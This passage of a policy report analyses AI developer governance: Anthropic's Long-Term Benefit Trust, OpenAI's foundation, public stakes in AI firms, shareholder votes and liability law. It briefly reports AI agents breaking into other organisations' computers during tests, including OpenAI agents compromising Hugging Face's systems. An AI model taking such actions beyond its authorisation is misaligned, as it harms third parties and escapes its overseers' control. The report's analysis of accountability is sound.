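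Weiss also questions whether people with no stake would know enough to make good decisions. A manager can harm the public by wanting the wrong thing or by misjudging a risk, and removing the manager's shares addresses only the first. Founders have usually spent years working on the technology, while outside directors learn about it at meetings. Anyone can foresee what would happen if an AI system that controlled nuclear missiles stopped obeying people, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill. A music recommender is easy to understand, but its effect on a country's culture is not, and an outsider may judge that effect better than the engineers. Outsiders may also block a safe product because they suspect that the founders' honest advice is self-serving.

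The trustees' backgrounds partly support this. Early members included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who left in 2024 to join the US government. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined. When Kingston reviewed the Trust some months later, it had only three members, not including Cuéllar. Kingston thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented, but the danger of losing control of AI less so. A physicist has since joined.

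Weiss mostly compares founders with outsiders as alternatives, but a designer can require both to agree. Suppose a company considers 100 models. Ninety would each benefit the public by $1 billion, and ten would each do $10 billion of harm. The founders recognise nine of the harmful models but release four of those for the profit, along with the one they missed. The outsiders recognise only six of the harmful models and wrongly block nine of the useful ones.

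| Who decides | Useful models released | Harmful models released | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders alone | 90 | 5 | $40bn |
| Outsiders alone | 81 | 4 | $41bn |
| Both must agree | 81 | 2 | $61bn |

The last row assumes that the outsiders catch six in ten of the harmful models the founders let through. They would catch fewer if the founders controlled what they heard. On these invented numbers, less competent outsiders are still worth having, provided they can block a release but cannot force one. If the useful models were worth $10 billion each, the founders alone would do better, because the outsiders would prevent only $30 billion of harm while mistakenly blocking nine useful models worth $90 billion.

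### What a cap on profits does

A cap works only on investors who mainly want profit from their shares. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups, according to figures Weiss cites. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 per cent ranked financial returns above strategic aims. A cloud company that wants early access to a model, or a large customer for its data centres, can get either even if the returns on its shares never reach the cap.

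Weiss also shows how a cap can make an investor oppose a safety measure. Two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. The company would gain $5 million on average, so an uncapped investor would gain $2.5 million and support the feature. An investor capped at $50 million would get $50 million if the feature paid off and $45 million if it did not, an average loss of $2.5 million, and would therefore oppose it.

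The effect depends on the size of the cap. At $500 million the cap would make no difference. At $5 million the investor would receive the same amount whatever happened, so even a slight concern for the public would be enough for the investor to support the feature.

For the same reason, the investor capped at $50 million would oppose a dangerous release that had an even chance of leaving the company worth $120 million or $90 million. A cap close to the likely payout discourages every kind of gamble, including the rare, enormous ones that limited liability makes attractive to owners. For a developer whose worst accidents would harm strangers, that may be worth the loss of some safety features. But the cap would be hard to keep at the right level, because a fast-growing company can be far below it one year and far above it a few years later.

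### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually fear that guardians without a stake will do too little, because founders, investors and staff press them every day and nobody rewards them for resisting. Fried and Reiter accept this but, using an ice-cream company as their main example, argue that guardians may also do too much and so harm both the investors and the mission.

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for about $326 million in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Opponents called for boycotts, and seven US states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26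 billion over the following months, according to Gioino.

The directors also failed to achieve their own goals. In 2022 Unilever overruled them and gave the Israeli partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the group, so the directors can no longer impose costs on Unilever. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and several safety-minded researchers later left.

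The Ben & Jerry's dispute probably does not explain all of the fall in Unilever's share price. Unilever also warned of rising costs that summer, and in January 2022 investors disliked its bid for a large consumer-health business. For about two decades before 2021, the directors and Unilever had settled their disagreements in private, so the public knows about the directors' major failure but little about what they may have achieved in those years.

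Guardians have a longer record in Denmark, where charitable foundations control several large companies. The foundations' boards also choose their own members, and no shareholder can dismiss them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies generally perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. There is less evidence on how the companies treat society, but it suggests that they do at least as well. However, Danish foundations usually own a large part of the company, so they resemble the OpenAI Foundation more than Anthropic's Trust. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already stable.

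### Who could end Anthropic's Trust

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because it included what they call a kill switch, which let a large enough majority of shareholders end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The Trust's lawyers called this a failsafe, and made the required majority rise as the Trust's power grew. Fried expects the trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly object, which would make them unlikely to cause a crisis like OpenAI's.

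*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders will seldom organise a vote over a small loss. If trustee-appointed directors delayed a model at a cost of $5 billion, a company worth $1,500 billion would lose about 0.3 per cent of its value. If they abandoned a model worth $500 billion, investors would stand to lose a third of their money and would have a strong reason to organise a vote. The trustees could therefore get their way in many small disputes but still be overruled on the most important decision.

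Fried regards that limit as an advantage, since it stops guardians from ruining a company by mistake. The disagreement is about whether, in a very large dispute, trustees are more likely to misjudge the danger or investors are more likely to remove trustees who are right. In the first case, removing the trustees benefits everyone. But Anthropic created the Trust for cases where the danger is real and would mostly hurt strangers, and investors have a financial reason to remove the trustees then too.

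Fried and Reiter's paper appeared months before Anthropic published its prospectus, and press accounts of it do not establish whether the clause survived the listing. A Reuters report carried by KSL shows that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust's special share will disappear or pass to someone who does not share its mission. In the second case, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but the report does not identify who could take the share away. An official should look for that information in the certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement.

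If the clause is still there, its effect depends on which votes count. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Amazon holds 1.92 billion shares and Google's parent company holds 1.79 billion, none of which carry a general vote. The table combines these figures with the founders' holdings.

| What the clause counts | Founders | Amazon and Google | Everyone else |
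|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on general matters | 61% | None | 39% |
| All outstanding shares | 13% | 28% | 59% |
| Class A shares only | 22% | None | 78% |

Suppose the clause requires 75 per cent. On the general vote, ending the Trust would take the founders' votes and just over a third of everyone else's. If all shares counted equally, Amazon and Google could together block it. If only Class A shares counted, outside investors could end the Trust without the founders only if 96 per cent of them agreed.

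So the listing may have shifted a check from investors mainly to the founders. In that case the trustees have less to fear from Wall Street than Gioino's headline suggests, and more to fear from the executives they are supposed to oversee. *What should I say publicly about accountability*, by a business ethics professor, raised a similar worry before the listing, that founder control might in effect exceed the Trust's power.

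### Founders with votes and little equity

Anthropic argues that its founders should have this much power. In a filing quoted by The Straits Times, it describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Weiss's argument about knowledge supports this arrangement. Founders understand the technology better than any trustee, and staff are more likely to follow them. Founders who also give away most of their shares have less to gain from a risky release. Seven people share the vote, so no founder can use it alone. Because investors cannot outvote them, the founders can accept a large loss without fearing that shareholders will dismiss them.

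But the "little equity" each founder kept after giving away 80 per cent would still be worth about $4 billion, since each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Founders may also take risks for reasons other than money. They may want to be first, or may believe that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals, and giving away shares would not weaken that belief. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

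The Trust's control of most board seats is a check on the founders, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. But if the founders can help end the Trust, that check depends on their willingness to leave it in place. A designer who wants founders and trustees to restrain each other should exclude the founders' votes from any decision about the Trust's future.

### Choices for the designer

A governance designer who gives power to people without a stake has to decide how those people are chosen, what they can block, who can remove them and how they get information. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered these questions differently.

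| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the guardians | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors | Seats stay empty, or the chief executive picks the candidates |
| What they can block | Any director, major transactions and model releases | Most directors | They never use the power, or the company calls a release a test to avoid it |
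| Who can remove them | Their fellow directors | A supermajority of shareholders, under the original clause | Guardians leave, or face a vote, during a dispute over safety |
| What they are told | The safety committee's chair can attend company board meetings | Trustees get advance notice of major changes | They learn of a danger from the press |

Guardians who choose their own successors are independent of investors, but they may pick friends or people who cause no trouble. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that a government could appoint one or a few directors, but not a majority. This would give regulators information and a say in board decisions. AI safety organisations or employees could appoint some directors instead. A government appointee will not always be the most cautious director, because governments also want AI for their armies. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon,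 a director from the defence department would presumably have argued for fewer restrictions.

A power to block releases does not prevent harm that happens before release. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests. Guardians therefore also need some power over training and testing, which should include small steps such as ordering another month of tests. If their only power is to replace the board, they may reasonably decide that no single danger justifies using it.

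Someone must be able to remove guardians who are incompetent or corrupt, but not in the middle of an argument about a release. A designer could let shareholders vote to remove them, but require published reasons and a six-month delay. Investors could then remove bad guardians, but could not use the vote to force the immediate release of a model. A court could deal with urgent misconduct.

The designer also has to decide who can act if the guardians do nothing. At Anthropic, the company and shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot. An attorney general can take a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation to court. According to research Weiss cites, such enforcement is often weak because attorneys general have few staff for it.

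Information is the cheapest of these things to provide. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's test in India only because an employee told one of them. Guardians could have their own engineers, the right to question any employee in private and a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's current annual revenue. If a developer says it wants strong guardians but will not pay for this, officials have good reason to doubt that it wants them.

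## Deciding whether to give the public a stake

Giving everyone a stake is the opposite of giving control to people with no stake. The argument is that if owners neglect the public because they are not the same people, the public should become an owner.

The hypothetical release case is a quick test of this. On average, the release raises the value of the company's shares by $15 billion and causes outsiders $85 billion in uncompensated harm.

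| Public's share of the company | Average gain on its shares | Unpaid harm | Public's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −$85bn | −$85bn |
| 5% | $0.75bn | −$85bn | −$84.25bn |
| 50% | $7.5bn | −$85bn | −$77.5bn |
| 100% | $15bn | −$85bn | −$70bn |

The public is better off without the release, whatever share it owns. But a public fund manager who considered only the value of the fund's shares would favour the release in every row where the fund owns some. Public ownership therefore prevents the harm only if whoever votes the public's shares also counts losses outside the fund and has enough votes to stop the release.

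Three recent proposals differ widely on who votes and who gets paid. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would let people all over the world buy shares in the leading developers. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

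| Proposal | Who votes | Who gets paid | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | Anyone who can afford shares | Partly real, since two more developers have listed |
| Sanders bill | A seven-member public commission | Everyone in the US | Not passed |
| OpenAI's offer | Not announced | The public, through a fund | No deal announced |

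### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In Bostrom's model, one or more listed companies develop AI, and individuals, funds and foreign governments can all invest. Any single country's holding might be capped at about 20 per cent. In his example, shares come in three classes, carrying one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but a company might sell the others only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Voting power could therefore be far out of proportion to investment. If 1 per cent of shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 per cent would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers his numbers only as an illustration and wants both votes and profits to be widely spread.

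The model is mainly meant to reduce conflict. A foreign power that owns part of an American developer has less reason to race against it, and rich investors everywhere have a reason to oppose seizure of the developer. The host government is largely responsible for preventing harm and could still block a release. Bostrom thinks shareholders might also care about how such powerful products affect their own lives, but in the release case, shareholders who care only about money still want to go ahead, wherever they live.

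Poor people cannot buy many shares. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but asks what the alternative is. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. It would be higher, at 0.96, if all Americans owned an AI project equally and nobody else owned any. However, shares in AI developers are probably less evenly spread than shares in general. For example, Amazon, Google and the founders together hold about two-fifths of Anthropic.

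When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. Anthropic and xAI's parent, SpaceX, have since listed, which is closer to his model, although founders and a trust have kept most of the control. Other developments are further from it. Bostrom wants governments to promise never to impose confiscatory taxes on an AI developer, but Sanders has since proposed taking half of each company.

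### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, leaving the fund with half of every class of stock. A company such as Google would first have to separate its AI business from the rest, so the public would get a stake in AI but not in web search.

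The fund would also get a new share for every new share the company issued to anyone else, which would make raising money expensive. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from a new investor. The fund's matching shares would take its stake to $55 billion, and the existing private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. Half of the new money would in effect go to the public, so private shareholders would raise less and probably build more slowly.

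An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. Members could not own shares in the companies. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and the directors they chose could legally pursue those goals at the expense of profit. The bill deals directly with the problem in the release case, because these directors could take the $85 billion into account.

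They might still be unable to stop the release. An early description in Fortune (2026) mentioned "equal board seats", but the bill gives the fund only as many seats as its shares can elect. Half the votes can defeat a resolution that needs a majority, but cannot pass one. A chief executive who already has authority to release models could therefore release one while the board was deadlocked. Anthropic would apparently have to issue second copies of the founders' special share and the trust's. It is unclear how the trust and the commission would then choose directors if they disagreed.

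The bill also gives up one of the main advantages of owning half of each competitor. The commission would own half of both Alder and Birch, the two rivals in the earlier example, so it would want both to wait. But the bill forbids it to vote in a way that coordinates competing companies, so it probably could not use its shares to make both wait.

Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American about $1,000 a year, according to a statement from his office. The annual payments would total 5 per cent of the fund's value, whatever the companies earn. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at its offering price, and 5 per cent of that is $37.5 billion a year. If Anthropic paid this as a dividend, it would owe its other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $75 billion a year, which is more than its current annual revenue rate of $68 billion. Munis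 (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, reports that Sanders, asked about companies that make no profit, answered that the public could not lose because it would get the shares for nothing. The public would have no purchase price to lose, but people who expected $1,000 a year would have a reason to want profits soon.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Altman told him that he supported public equity but not 50 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge such a law as unconstitutional. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. He is still pressing the issue, and told the Senate in December that AI is a "national emergency", according to The New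 Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*.

### OpenAI's 5 per cent

OpenAI's reported offer was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Altman proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. None of the others publicly agreed. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026), a person familiar with Anthropic's position said in July that the company had held no such talks with the government, although Anthropic has separately suggested a public wealth fund.

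If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $6 a year from OpenAI's contribution, or about $10 at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking later in the year. It is unclear from the reports who would vote the shares, but this hardly matters at OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and a 5 per cent holder could not elect one.

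Investors quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) saw the offer as a publicity stunt or a way to win favour. The timing supports their view, because news of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, long before that delay. President Trump has since told *TIME* "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

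### Computing power instead of shares

In a 2024 podcast, Altman suggested giving everybody a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. This resembles a dividend paid in kind. It would give people no vote, and their slice would be worth more once the company released a better model. The slice might also be small. If one-twentieth of $100 billion worth of annual computing were divided among all Americans, each would get about $15 worth a year.

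Another option is publicly owned compute, in which a government buys the machines. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 advanced chips. Researchers with no stake in a developer can use such machines to study AI models, including their dangers. This gives a government useful knowledge, but a machine of this size gives it very little influence over the largest developers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google, by comparison, covered up to a million chips.

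### An investor who owns a little of everything

Millions of people already own part of the AI industry through pension and index funds. These diversified owners also hold shares in most other listed companies, including those that an AI disaster would damage. Suppose an investor owns 0.1 per cent of every listed company in the world, and those companies would bear 30 per cent of the $85 billion in unpaid harm from the invented release.

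| Effect of the release on the investor | Average |
|---|---|
| Share of the developer's gain | +$30m |
| Share of the developer's loss | −$15m |
| Share of other companies' unpaid harm | −$25.5m |
| Total | −$10.5m |

This diversified investor wants the developer to wait, while a founder with the same 0.1 per cent stake and no other shares would go ahead, expecting to gain $15 million. The investor prefers waiting only when listed companies bear more than about 18 per cent of the unpaid harm.

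So broad ownership can correct part of the error that a single large stake leaves in place, but only where the harm lowers share prices. If most of the harm fell on patients, public services and small family businesses, and listed companies bore only 10 per cent of it, the investor would lose $8.5 million through those companies and would favour the release after all.

A typical index investor's money is also concentrated in a few companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If the release brought those suppliers enough new orders to add $11 billion to their combined value, the investor's total would become slightly positive.

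Fund managers usually cast the votes on the shares they hold for clients. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, according to a 2017 estimate that Bostrom cites. If a manager held 8 per cent of every company for its clients and charged them 0.05 per cent a year, stopping the release would save the clients $840 million but bring the manager only $420,000 a year in extra fees. Challenging a powerful company could easily cost more, and rival funds would benefit equally without paying for it.

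### What shareholders have voted for

Shareholders have shown some interest in AI risks. The research firm Morningstar studied 15 proposals about AI at US-listed companies in the 2024 and 2025 proxy seasons. They won 30 per cent support on average, adjusted for insiders' shares, while about 400 other environmental and social proposals won 16 per cent, according to IPE. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports average support of 27.9 per cent for proposals of every kind in 2026, based on figures from the voting-services company Broadridge and without the same adjustment.

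Founders' votes can outweigh substantial support for a proposal among other shareholders. In June 2026 a Canadian church pension plan asked Shopify, an e-commerce company, to commit to respecting human rights in its use of AI. Shareholders rejected the proposal by 86 per cent to 14. The group that filed it for the pension plan estimated that almost 27 per cent of independent shareholders voted for it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). The chief executive has 40 per cent of the votes through a special founder share and related holdings.

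The same month, more than 40 investors asked Alphabet for a report on how governments use its cloud and AI services, and whether these could assist surveillance or repression. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed the request, which Alphabet's management opposed. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investors themselves thought they were unlikely to win a majority. The coalition directly held $2.2 billion of shares in a company worth $4.4 trillion, or one share in 2,000, and Page and Brin have just over half the votes.

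Most of these proposals are for a report or a policy, and passing one would not have held back a model. Some are about profit. For example, in December 2026 SOC Investment Group (2026) published a proposal asking Amazon to disclose the return on its AI spending, including its investments in AI developers, because shareholders "need to know" whether the money is paying off. That is a reasonable request from shareholders, but the disclosure would not cover harm to other people.

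Such requests have also become harder to win. In the 2026 season, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals, down from 951, and about 7 per cent of those that reached a vote won a majority, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). ISS, a firm that advises large investors how to vote, supported 13 per cent of social proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive* (2026).

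### When the regulator owns shares

A government is in a stronger position than a pension fund because it can write the rules, but this is also the main objection to making it a shareholder. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives a government a financial reason to help that company grow. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares a government shareholder to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

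The US government already has part of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent and so has a claim on about a fifth of what a profitable developer earns. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $150 billion of harm and cost developers $100 billion in profits. The Treasury would lose $21 billion in tax. If it also owned 5 per cent of the developers, it would lose about $25 billion in total, and with 50 per cent it would lose about $60 billion. The rule is worth having in all three cases, but a larger stake means that adopting it makes the budget harder to balance.

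A stake is also more visible than a tax. The US government paid $8.9 billion for its 9.9 per cent of Intel in August 2025. The shares rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Officials can take credit for a gain like that, and they would have to explain any rule that wiped it out.

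Some evidence suggests that regulators are more lenient with organisations the state owns. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned US power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face penalties. Governments ran those organisations themselves, so a minority stake in a developer might have a much weaker effect.

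Critics also expect a government to protect the companies it owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, expects Sanders's plan to lead the government to protect AI companies from failure. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects government stakes in general to lead to protection from competition. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that the critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

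The events of 2026 don't clearly support the objection. The government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, or when its export controls kept two of Anthropic's models out of use worldwide for most of June. It still owned none in September, when Trump rejected calls to slow AI down, citing competition with China. A government can evidently be strict or lax for reasons unrelated to share prices, though owning shares would give it one more reason to be lax.

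### Non-voting shares, separate funds and taxes

One safeguard suggested by supporters of public stakes is to limit the government's voting power. Before the Intel deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares and so could not meddle in the business, according to Fortune (2025). The government ended up taking ordinary shares, but it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Such limits protect a company from political interference, which a developer that has quarrelled with the Pentagon might well want. But the state still has a financial reason to regulate the company leniently, and it gives up votes it could have used to prevent harm.

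With a separate fund, one body holds the shares and another makes the rules. Norway goes further by letting its fund invest only abroad, so the fund doesn't own the domestic companies that the Norwegian government licenses and inspects. A US fund that held shares in American developers could not follow that rule. Sanders's commissioners would have some independence, but the Congress that wrote AI laws would also decide how to spend the fund's payments. Voters would also pay attention to those laws, because one that cut the value of AI companies by a fifth would eventually cut a $1,000 payment to $800.

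In the release case, the voters would be wrong to resent such a law. If the fund owned half of the company, the release would add about $22 per American to its value. If the unpaid harm fell evenly on Americans, the expected cost to each would be $250. Voters might still resent the law because the $22 would appear in the share price straight away, while the $250 is a guess about an accident that will probably not happen.

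If the government taxes profits, it doesn't have to choose which companies to own, so it has no particular reason to prefer OpenAI to a new rival. The tax raises money only when companies are profitable, which suits a young industry but would not fund payments to the public next year. The Treasury would still lose revenue when a rule reduced profits, as it does with every other industry the government taxes and regulates.

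### Sharing the gains and controlling the risk

Much of the difficulty comes from using one block of shares both to pay the public and to protect it. Payment requires a right to some of the company's cash flow, while protection requires a right to control some of its decisions, and a government can obtain either right without the other. In 2025, for example, the U.S. government acquired a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain corporate decisions.

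| Arrangement | Pays the public | Can stop a release | Cost to the state's shareholding if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Yes | No | No shares, but less tax |
| Non-voting shares | Yes | No | A fall in their value |
| Voting shares in a separate fund | Yes | Only with enough votes or directors | A fall in their value |
| Golden share with no claim on profits | No | Yes, if its terms cover releases | None |
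| Law that lets a regulator block releases | No | Yes | None |

An official who wants both revenue and control could combine two measures, for example a tax on profits and a regulator with legal power over releases. The regulator's budget and its staff's pay should not depend on the tax. A golden share would be quicker to use than a new law, but a president could also use it to demand military work or favours. Its terms should therefore name the dangers that justify a veto and let a court review each veto.

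Paying the public a share of AI's profits may still help with safety by giving people a reason to complain when a regulator blocks too much. A regulator may do this because it gets blamed for an accident but gets little credit for a cure it allows. People would also complain about good rules, so the payments should come from the whole industry over many years and not depend on a single release.

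## Making owners pay for harm to others

If owning shares does not protect the public enough, lawmakers can instead increase how much the existing owners could lose. In the hypothetical release case, a company worth $1.5 trillion gains $30 billion by accepting a 1 per cent chance of $10 trillion in harm, most of which its owners can ignore. Some remedies make the company pay for a larger share of the harm. Others raise the maximum its owners can lose, or make them pay earlier, after smaller accidents.

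### What the law provides in December 2026

The United States has no federal liability law written for AI, so victims rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports how lawyers at a congressional event in October applied it to AI agents. Someone who claims negligence must generally show that the developer had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. A product liability claim can also succeed if a court accepts that the AI system is a product and finds it defective.

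OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would still need evidence that OpenAI was careless in isolating or monitoring the agents, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. If the repairs cost $5 million, ordinary damages would be about $5 million, even if the agents nearly caused much greater harm.

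Developers also try to pass the cost on. Dickinson Wright, a law firm, points out that one large provider's commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Several lawsuits test how far existing rules reach. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Adams was not the user, so the case concerns an external harm. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. That claim may be hard to win because negligence law normally requires an injury, and no such catastrophe has happened.

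From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive is due to treat software as a product, so people injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital that lost money in an attack could not. The European Commission dropped a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

### Fines and revenues

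Regulators can fine a developer without waiting for a victim to sue. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The table applies both limits to recent revenue.

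| Developer | Revenue at a yearly rate | EU limit at 3% | Time to earn New York's $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68bn | $2.0bn | 8 minutes |
| OpenAI | About $50bn | $1.5bn | 11 minutes |
| Meta | $201bn | $6.0bn | 3 minutes |

The European limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which makes a large difference for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $2.5 billion, and 3 per cent of that is $75 million. Three per cent of its revenue for the same months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

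Fines of this size can enforce duties that cost little to perform. If publishing a proper safety framework costs $20 million, a 10 per cent chance of a $2 billion fine is enough reason to publish it. But even if a $2 billion fine were certain, it would not stop a release that earned $30 billion. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is a greater threat. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in Europe, a full ban would cost it $13.6 billion a year.

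The American state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Tam's *United States* lists California's law, in force since January 2026, New York's law, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. These laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, while a federal draft from June would allow $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could then cost $90 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

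### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. US law already applies it to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous to others whatever precautions people take. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Although using AI is now common, developing the most capable models is still uncommon, because only a few companies do it.

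Strict liability suits AI partly because nobody knows which precautions would be enough. A victim who sues for negligence has to identify something the developer should have done, and may fail because no known method would have made the model safe. Under strict liability, the developer has to decide whether to release a model it doesn't know how to make safe, and has to pay if the model causes harm.

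Under strict liability, some useful models will not be released, because a developer that pays for all the harm still cannot charge for all the benefits. Supporters can answer that governments should reward the benefits with a subsidy and still make the developer pay for the harm. Governments do this for some medicines, though they would struggle to value the benefits of a general-purpose model.

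Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem. One advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to know which precautions to require, because a company liable for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for them itself, provided it can pay.

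### Bills that would make developers pay

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On that description, Hugging Face would have a strong claim against OpenAI. A hospital attacked by a criminal with a paid account would have a less clear claim, because the model did what its user intended. An official reading the final text should check whether "unintended" means unintended by the developer or by the user.

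Other bills differ mainly in who could bring a claim and what they would have to prove. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would add criminal penalties. According to Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, a New Jersey bill would cover injuries to chatbot users even when the provider took all reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, has written a model law for states.

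| Proposal | When the developer would pay | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft |
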